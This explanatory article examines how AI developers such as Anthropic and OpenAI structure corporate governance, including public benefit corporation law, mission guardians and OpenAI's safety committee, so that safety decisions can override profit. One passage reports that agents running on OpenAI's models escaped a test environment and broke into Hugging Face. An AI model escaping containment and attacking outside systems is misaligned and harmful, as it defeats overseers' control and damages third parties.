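# How AI companies can arrange their governance so that safety decisions can override profit

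## Why would an AI developer need special arrangements to put safety before profit?

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company, for whose benefit, and who can replace the people in charge. It has become a safety issue at companies that develop advanced AI, because some of them tell investors that their product could do enormous harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus in October 2026, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If such a company judges a model too dangerous to release on schedule, investors, lenders, business partners and employees with shares could lose money from the delay. Anthropic and its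 rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have built unusual legal structures that they say will keep them able to choose such a delay.

### Who answers to whom

Stockholders invest in a company in exchange for shares, and they elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law gives the job of managing the business to the board rather than the stockholders.

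Stockholders have power over a company's directors. When Anthropic announced its own governance structure in 2023, it listed the usual sources of this power: stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares, so directors gain and lose money along with stockholders. Nobody else, including customers and the general public, has these rights.

The right to sue rests on fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act with care and loyalty for those they serve, by default the corporation and its stockholders. The view that directors should therefore run a company for its stockholders' financial benefit is called shareholder primacy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta stockholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors should avoid profits that damage the wider economy, because most investors own shares across that economy. The Delaware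 judge, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duty to their own company's stockholders only as investors in that company. Laster added that founders who want different duties can write them into the company's charter.

### How much profit an ordinary board can give up

In practice, the business judgment rule makes shareholder primacy less strict than it sounds. Under this rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake in the outcome. Two cases that lawyers often cite to show how strict the law is also show how much freedom it leaves directors.

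In the older case, Henry Ford's company had a surplus of almost $112 million in 1916. Ford stopped paying special dividends, planned to roughly double the plant, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which by the court's estimate gave up at least $48 million a year. He also said openly that he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who were minority stockholders, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it.

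Then the court let Ford go ahead with most of the plan. "The judges are not business experts", the court wrote, and it left the expansion alone and counted prices and wages among the things directors decide. Ford lost on the dividend because the company would still have held nearly $30 million after paying for every planned building. The legal scholar Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit a gratuitous remark. Courts in other states need not follow it either, though ProMarket, an economics publication, points out that it has long influenced American law.

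The second case comes from Delaware, so it matters more for AI companies. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran craigslist, a classifieds site that let nearly everyone advertise for free and made no great effort to earn more. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the shares for $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster each received $8 million. When eBay later launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made it hard to sell its existing shares as a single block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chancellor Chandler (2010) struck down the plan, holding that people who choose a for-profit corporation and take an outsider's money must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

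The ruling is narrower than it may seem. eBay had not challenged the free listings, and Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for them. He applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule because the pill was a defensive measure, and he found that the two directors had adopted it largely to punish eBay. For ordinary decisions, he restated the lenient rule, under which judges will accept a rational view that higher wages, charity or a particular culture eventually benefits stockholders.

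The board of an ordinary corporation is probably legally safe if it studies a model's test results and postpones release because a disaster would bring ruinous liability, lost customers and hostile regulation. It takes a much greater legal risk if it announces that it is sacrificing its stockholders' interests for humanity. In *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, warned that an ordinary company "could be sued for not deploying AI" that might cause a worldwide disaster, if holding it back hurt profits. He is correct, since any stockholder can file a suit, but whether the suit would succeed depends a good deal on how candid the directors had been about their reasons.

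### Why investors and the public want different things

Even a board that is allowed to delay may not want to, because the expected gains and losses favor going ahead. The following example is hypothetical, and its figures are not estimates of real risks.

Suppose that holding a model back for three months would cost its developer $3 billion in revenue and lower the chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm avoided is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. Counting the whole $3 billion as a loss to society overstates the loss, since some customers will buy later, but even then the expected net benefit to the public is $7 billion.

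Suppose the company would bear 1% of the damage, through lawsuits, lost business and so on. It would then be spending $3 billion to save itself an expected $0.1 billion, which is 1% of $10 billion.

With these costs, the public gains from the delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.03 percentage points, while the company gains only if it cuts the risk by more than 3 points, a hundred times as much. Raising the company's share of the damage can only partly close this gap, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For the delay to pay for itself, the company would have to bear 30% of the damage, or $3 trillion. The top estimate for Anthropic's stock-market value is $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If the catastrophe would completely wipe out a developer worth that much, the delay would save the developer 0.001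 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion, which is still less than the delay would cost its stockholders.

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and the standard example is a factory that keeps the profit while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Anthropic applies this idea to itself, arguing that the larger the externalities, the less the default rules of corporate governance serve people who have no contract with the company.

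Investors are also members of the public, and one who owns a slice of the whole economy might well prefer the delay. McRitchie argued roughly this, but directors' default duty does not extend to investors' interests outside the company. The delay also does less good if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. In a real case, nobody would know the 0.1 figure. Directors would argue over whether it was 0.1 or 0.001, and people who stood to lose $3 billion would have a strong reason to believe the lower one.

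### How the pressure reaches the board

Lawsuits are one source of pressure to put profit first, but probably not the strongest, because of the business judgment rule. The fear of being sued may influence boards more than lawsuits themselves do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) discusses an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards choose profit partly because they believe the law requires it, whether or not it does.

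Votes are a more direct source of pressure, because whoever elects the directors can elect different ones, who can then replace the chief executive. A company can block this pressure by selling shares that carry few votes. Laster noted that Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but had firm majority control. The Los Angeles Times column complains that Anthropic's public stockholders will likewise have "zero voice in how the company is run". Founder control of this kind removes the outside pressure, but the company's decisions then depend on what the founders want.

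Big investors in private companies usually negotiate board seats and vetoes when they invest, rather than waiting for a board election. Craigslist's voting rules let eBay fill one of three board seats by itself, and eBay could also block a range of company decisions until it began to compete with craigslist. Anthropic created a board seat for its later investors, saying this would give their perspective direct representation. One director cannot outvote the others, but can learn of a delay while it is still a proposal and object then.

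Investors can also decline to invest again. This may be the most serious threat to a company that spends ahead of its income, because an investor needs neither a majority nor a legal argument to do it. According to the same column, Anthropic might raise about $100 billion in its share sale. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). Investors who have funded that race will want an explanation if the company stops for safety reasons.

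Once a company is publicly listed, its share price puts constant pressure on it. Hart and Zingales described how this can wear down a company's social commitments, which they called "amoral drift". A bidder offers to buy the company at a premium, planning to drop its costly commitments. Each small stockholder knows that one holding will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Anticipating this, directors drop the commitments themselves to keep the bidder away. Pressure from investors can also favor safety. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that investors' near-term concern is whether "model misbehavior" will keep AI companies from growing (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). That gives a developer a commercial reason to prevent failures that scare off customers, but much less reason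 to pay for protection against an unlikely disaster that would mostly harm other people. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that his company would not list for now, amid mounting safety risks, which at least spares it the pressure of a public share price.

Lenders and suppliers can influence a safety decision without a vote, because the company owes them money whatever its board decides. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to a filing reported by the Hindustan Times. These are purchase contracts rather than loans, but the payments would still fall due during a delay, much as loan repayments would. At the full monthly rate, three months of SpaceXAI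 payments would come to $9.3 billion, three times the lost revenue in the invented example.

Employees can also push a developer to put profit before safety, and corporate lawyers have thought about this source of pressure least. Developers pay their staff partly in shares, and a delay can make those shares worth less. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and business partners with a large stake in a company's future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against pressure from their stockholders but not from this group. Its main evidence is that employees and Microsoft got Altman reinstated at OpenAI in November 2023, days after the board had fired him.

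### Why the arrangements have to come first

Karnofsky made an early public case for such arrangements in a February 2023 post. He thought an AI company might one day need to do things that were good for the world but bad for its bottom line, and he argued that it should start preparing at once. It could give the final decisions to people who care about the outcome for humanity and are legally free to act on it. It could work out in advance when it would stop training more powerful models. It could also choose employees and investors who were likely to accept such decisions, and warn them that the decisions might come. He wrote that he would not want to run a company through that moment with "lots of angry employees and investors asking about the value of their equity shares". Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. Anthropic says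 it had already written an early version of its own oversight body into its first large investment documents in 2021.

The main reason to make these arrangements early is that stockholders can block them later. A Delaware company generally has to amend its charter to change who elects its directors, and the amendment needs stockholders' votes. Once a model has failed a safety test, every stockholder can estimate how much money the amendment would cost. Some years earlier, nobody could have made that estimate, and investors who disliked the terms could have paid less for their shares or not invested.

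Craigslist shows the risk of waiting until after taking investment to protect a company's values. Newmark and Buckmaster tried to lock in theirs more than three years after they had taken eBay's money. The date was not Chandler's legal ground for striking down their poison pill, but he gave weight to the fact that they had chosen the corporate form and accepted the investment. He observed that if they had been the only stockholders affected, "there would be no one to object". A founder who writes the company's purpose and the directors' duties into the charter before selling any shares is close to that position.

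Binding a company early also carries a risk, because the founders may bind it to the wrong thing. Karnofsky thought that commitments about specific situations should generally be non-binding, because the future is too hard to predict. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describe a compromise in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They built in several ways to amend the structure, one of which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the consent of the trustees who are supposed to guard the mission. This protects against a bad design or bad trustees, but it also gives the people who would lose money from a safety decision a way to undo the commitment.

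### Permission, will and means

A developer that wants to be able to stop needs three things that are easily confused: legal permission to forgo profit, decision-makers who want to use that permission, and the means to survive the cost.

Legal permission to put safety before profit is the easiest part to get. An ordinary board already has a fair amount of it, and the board of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests, has more. But directors with permission to act may still not do so. Anthropic became a public benefit corporation and then said this was not enough, because its directors were still accountable only to stockholders. Directors' willingness to act depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them, and what they personally own.

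Whether a developer can afford to delay for safety gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like a plain finance question. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. A company with that much cash could absorb a $3 billion delay without much trouble. But he also puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and with bills of that size, a pause of a year or more would be much harder to absorb. Cash also will not buy back the ground a developer loses to its competitors while it waits. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

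## What does a public benefit corporation allow, and what does it require?

Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation, or PBC, since August 2013. A PBC is in most respects an ordinary for-profit company, and sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law set out the differences. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware PBCs, so these sections set the minimum their directors must do for anyone besides stockholders.

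### The text of the statute

To become a PBC under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a company must state in its charter that it is one and name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good purpose qualifies, since the definition covers a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on any group of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Anthropic's stated benefit, as quoted by Morley and colleagues, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

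Section 365 requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board could let public safety decide nearly every close call, or almost none, and could still say that it had balanced the three.

The same section protects directors who make these judgments. A decision that involves the balance satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes it as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

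Owning the company's stock does not alone give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director who stands to gain millions from a release can therefore still count as disinterested. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal decisions or ones made in bad faith. If a director without a conflict fails to balance the required interests, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under section 365, unless the charter provides otherwise.

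At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then reports the facts and assesses the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require that. An AI developer can release several generations of models between statements.

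### Who can go to court

Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. The Delaware Code's older text, *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the PBC threshold only to derivative suits, but the current text applies it to any suit to enforce the duty.

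The two thresholds differ greatly for a large AI developer. At $2 trillion, the top estimate for Anthropic's stock-market value, 2% of the shares would be worth $40 billion. If a company of that size were private, only its founders and largest investors could reach the threshold. Once it is listed, $2 million of stock, one-millionth of the company, is enough. A listing therefore lets much smaller stockholders sue, whether they think the board cares too little about the mission or too much.

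The general public has no such right. Under Section 365, the public benefit provisions do not give directors a duty to anyone who has an interest in the benefit or is affected by the company. The subchapter also gives no enforcement role to a regulator or attorney general. People injured by a model might still sue the company under ordinary injury law, but they could do that whatever its corporate form, and usually only after the harm.

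### The first ruling on directors' duties

On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first written Delaware decision on what PBC directors owe stockholders in a sale of control. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower's agreements with its own lenders required it to hold $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise new money.

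Two lenders that already owned 25.5% of MPower's stock offered to rescue the company. They would lend it about $28 million and could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company, and the deal also let them appoint most of the board. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers, and then accepted the lenders' offer without a stockholder vote.

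Some of the other stockholders, whose combined share could fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued the committee for not searching hard enough for a better deal. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether judges should still examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its everyday decisions. In that closer review, judges would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonableness.

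Cook did not have to settle that question, because the safe harbor was enough to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they had to allege failures concerning all three interests, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), but their complaint was only about price. Cook took the "sound judgment" test to be whether the company had received essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received cash that it badly needed.

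This is strong protection for directors, though it comes from a single trial court decision. The ruling is weak evidence that the balancing duty changes what boards do. Cooley points out that the defense won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance. Cook therefore never had to decide whether the committee had considered the students.

### A board delays a model for six months

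Suppose a PBC's board holds back a finished model for six months because tests suggest that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The law permits the delay and lets the directors be honest about their reasons. They can write in the board's minutes that they expect stockholders to lose money and think public safety is worth the loss. An ordinary corporation's board would be wiser to describe the same delay as protection against lawsuits and lost customers.

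The board cannot ignore the stockholders altogether. Its directors need to learn what the delay will cost as well as what the tests found, and a director with a large stake in a competitor should take no part in the decision. A stockholder above the threshold could sue, but would have to allege that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the delay. If the board had the test results and a cost estimate when it decided, the suit would probably fail as early as the one against MPower's directors did.

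The safe harbor covers only directors' duties to the company and its stockholders. A customer could still sue over a missed delivery date, and a lender could still demand repayment, whatever the board's reasons for waiting. MPower's directors had all the freedom the statute gives but still signed away control of the company because it was short of cash.

### A board releases a model that its safety staff oppose

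The law also permits a board to go ahead with a release that its safety staff advise against, as long as the directors understood the warning and weighed it. They might decide that the revenue, the benefits to users and the danger of falling behind a less careful rival outweigh the risk. The statute does not even require a board to have a safety policy.

The law does require the board's decision to be informed and disinterested. Directors who approved the release without learning what the staff had found would struggle to show that their decision was informed. A director who would receive a bonus for the launch would have trouble claiming to be disinterested.

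The safety staff could not sue as employees, and the people at risk could not sue to enforce the balance at all. Employees who own shares might be able to sue, because stockholders can pool their holdings, and a few early employees of a listed developer could plausibly own $2 million worth between them. Before suing, they could use their right as stockholders to demand company records, which Cook twice noted MPower's stockholders had not done. Minutes that recorded a serious warning but no discussion of it would be useful evidence.

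Even so, *Drakes Landing* may weaken these employees' case. If a complaint fails because it addresses only price, one that addresses only safety might fail too, although Cook did not have to decide that. Damages are also unlikely. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that Cook thought the usual charter clause excusing directors from damages would probably have protected MPower's committee. (Simmerman also helped design Anthropic's Trust.) The useful remedy would be a court order stopping the release, which the employees would need to get before the model was out.

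### A buyer with no safety policy offers a high price

Suppose two companies bid for an AI developer. One offers $120 a share and has no safety policy, while the other offers $100 and promises to keep the developer's testing program. An ordinary board can usually refuse to sell, but once it decides to sell control, *Revlon* pushes it toward the $120 offer. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's board may take the $100 offer because it trusts that buyer more. The PBC form changes the law most in sales of control, because that is when ordinary directors have the least freedom.

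The PBC's board may also take the $120. It must inform itself about what the buyer is likely to do with the models, but it can then conclude that the gain to stockholders matters more. Directors with a personal interest in either bid should not decide between them. Stockholders who missed out on the extra $20, or who thought the board had sacrificed the mission, could sue if they met the threshold, but they would have to overcome the safe harbor. Sidley adds that the safe harbor can also defeat a claim that the buyer helped the directors breach their duties, so it protects a reckless buyer as much as a careful one.

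A bidder the board rejects can appeal to the stockholders, who could elect directors willing to sell. The balancing duty binds only directors, so stockholders may vote for whatever pays them most. Craigslist's founders tried to keep eBay out with a poison pill and lost in court. A PBC's board would have a better argument for a poison pill, because its charter names a purpose besides profit, but *Drakes Landing* does not settle whether that would be enough. Anthropic tries to address this weakness with separate classes of shares, which determine who elects its board.

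### Permission without compulsion

The main objection to the PBC form is that it lets directors give up profit for safety but seldom requires them to, while the people with the most to lose cannot enforce anything. The record so far supports it. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported in 2025 that no Delaware PBC had been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars could not find any case of someone enforcing a public benefit. *Drakes Landing* has not changed this, because the stockholders in that case were suing over money.

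Defenders of the form can reply that permission is valuable in itself because it removes a legal excuse for putting profit first. A chief executive who wants to release a dangerous model cannot tell the board that the law requires it to maximize profit. If Hart and Zingales are right that boards choose profit partly because they think they must, a duty to balance profit against other interests should change some decisions without any lawsuit. The duty also weakens the threat of stockholders suing a company for not deploying its AI, which worried Karnofsky.

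This reply is correct but easy to overstate. The additional permission gives a board that wants to release a model no reason to hold it back. Ordinary boards also already have wide discretion over when to release a product, so the permission matters mainly when directors want to say openly that stockholders will lose money, or when they are selling control of the company.

A company's charter can be stricter than the statute. It can treat a failure to balance the required interests as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages, and it can require public reports or outside certification. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

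Most listed PBCs have not done much of this. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, studied the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. He compared seventeen of them with ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market. None of the nineteen made it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission, and PBC charters limited stockholder suits as much as ordinary companies' charters did. The PBCs' boards and their social and environmental ratings were also essentially indistinguishable from those of ordinary companies.

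Dammann is more hopeful than these results might suggest. Twelve of the nineteen had a certificate, directly or through a subsidiary, from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental impact. But the certificate covers only a company's record before it was issued. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs were more likely to adopt protective charter terms, and Dammann takes this as a sign that companies are still learning. He therefore advises lawmakers to hold off on stricter rules. Fan and Nguyen (2025), who study AI startups in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require each startup's board to have a safety committee.

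Nineteen companies is a small sample, and the number has not grown much since. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counted nearly two dozen in 2026, including companies that were only planning to list. A study of charters also cannot show whether PBC directors made different decisions. Dammann's advice to wait makes sense for companies whose mistakes are small enough to learn from, but a company developing advanced AI may not be one of them.

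### How a company can drop the status

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter, which requires approval from the board and from the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares. Delaware used to make conversion much harder in both directions. Becoming a PBC required the votes of 90% of the shares under the 2013 law and two-thirds from 2015, as Dammann records, and leaving required two-thirds. The Delaware General Assembly's original act also gave stockholders appraisal rights when a company converted, so those who objected could have a court set a fair price for their shares and be paid in cash.

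Amendments in 2020 removed both the supermajority votes and the appraisal rights. Cooley describes the change as making it easier to become a PBC, but it also made it easier to stop being one. Holders of just over a third of the shares could once block an exit, but now it takes half.

A company can put a higher voting threshold back into its charter, but only four of the nineteen companies Dammann studied had done so to protect their PBC status. Of the other fifteen, thirteen required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so they almost certainly knew about the option. Nine of the nineteen had classes of stock with unequal votes, which usually keep founders in control and can protect a mission for as long as the founders believe in it.

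A founder-led company can drop the status quietly, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did. It incorporated in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law also required a yearly assessment and a public report on its impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

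In May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported the change the following year, citing CNBC and Nevada secretary of state records. Few people seem to have noticed in the meantime. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations, and xAI's lawyers still described it as one in court.

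## How can OpenAI's nonprofit stop a release?

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. In agreements with two state attorneys general in October 2025, OpenAI promised to keep the committee's power, which Delaware's PBC law does not provide. OpenAI also could not drop its public purpose as quietly as xAI did, because the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees.

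### From a nonprofit lab to a company under a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, with capped profits for investors, to raise money for that mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and advocates critical of the company's later changes, describes the nonprofit's power over this subsidiary as management-level control. On paper, the mission took priority over profit in every kind of decision. The nonprofit's board used its control when it fired Altman in 2023.

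In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority stockholder that paid for charitable work in health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's recapitalization because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Under pressure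 from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The deal closed on October 28, 2025, after OpenAI had made 20 concessions. The Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, as LAist reported. The nonprofit no longer runs the business, but it chooses the company's directors and has a direct say over safety and security.

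### The chain of authority

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, sets out the nonprofit's powers over OpenAI Group. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a power to remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. This makes the Foundation a mission guardian, a body that investors do not choose and that can override them to protect a company's stated purpose.

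Investors have no power over the Foundation's own board, but they can push back by removing OpenAI Group directors. This takes a two-thirds stockholder vote, and Not For Private Gain notes that they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, the other stockholders need about 90% of the remaining votes (66.7 ÷ 74). On a board of nine, they could then remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors would find it hard to take over the board this way, but they could remove a director who kept voting for delays as a warning to the others.

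The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release. According to OpenAI (2024), OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Altman was one of its first four members. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but Kolter may attend all of that company's board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors receive.

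Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provided for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

Suppose OpenAI Group wants to release a model that has passed the company's tests, but the committee thinks the tests missed something. The committee can refuse approval. If executives released the model anyway, they would presumably breach the contract, and the Foundation could go to court or replace OpenAI Group's directors. The new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. If the Foundation's directors allowed the release for commercial reasons, either attorney general could sue them for neglecting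 the mission.

A release does not need the attorneys general's approval. They get 21 days' notice of changes of control, changes to the mission and cuts to the OpenAI Class N powers. In California, the notice requirement also covers moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice gives them time to object, and they can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also tell Bonta's office in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. The agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing.

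### Decisions in which money may not count

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On all other issues, the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation applies.

Under the clause, OpenAI Group's directors, unlike an ordinary PBC's board, may not treat the cost of a delay as a reason to release a model, even if that cost is billions of dollars. If they overruled their safety staff only for the revenue, they would violate the charter.

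The memorandum ties the clause to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter depart from the usual rule that the board manages the company. Delaware judges have barely begun to interpret the PBC balancing duty, so it is unclear how they would treat a charter that removes that duty for one kind of decision.

A bigger weakness may be that directors can find reasons to release in the mission itself. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this could vote to release a risky model without considering stockholders. Another could argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and could cite the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles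 (separate from OpenAI Group's corporate charter) that lists technical leadership beside long-term safety. Because revenue also funds the mission, a ban on considering money is hard to enforce.

The OpenAI Charter also promises that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

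The wording of the mission gives directors even more discretion. Fortune (2026) traced changes to the mission in OpenAI's filings and reported that the current version does not mention safety. It quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who expects that it "will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". His concern is reasonable, though the memorandum partly addresses it. The clause requires directors to apply the mission to safety questions whether or not the mission contains the word, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. An attorney general who sued over a reckless release could rely on both.

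### What "safety and security" covers

Everything above depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and no full definition is public. The memorandum is partly circular because it covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", including everything SSC members decide in that role. It describes the committee's job as overseeing safety and security processes and practices in "model development and deployment".

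That phrase is broad enough to include training and internal testing. But the memorandum only mentions halting releases, and a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the committee can stop releases but not tests, it could not have stopped the test that led to the attack. The committee's general power to require "mitigation measures" may well allow it to stop tests, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

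Outsiders cannot check how far the committee's authority extends because OpenAI has not published the documents that define it. These are the written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out that authority, and the contract that creates the approval right. Bonta's office was supposed to receive a copy of the contract, so California may know more than the public does. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to release both documents. It also asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how much "safety and security" covers. In 2025, the group had already regretted that the mission-only rule did not clearly cover lobbying, since a company can lobby to weaken safety rules without releasing anything.

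The committee's authority over releases seems clearer. Sizov (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article for a Ukrainian website, reported that the committee has the final say on new models such as Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued, alleging that it had betrayed its mission by becoming a for-profit business. According to the trial transcript, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, which had also delayed models, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

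This is sworn testimony, so it carries more weight than a company blog post. It shows that the committee does more than approve whatever reaches it. It does not show what happens when a delay is expensive, because the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes do not identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length. Executives may have accepted the requests without pushback because they respect the committee, or because a short delay cost the company little.

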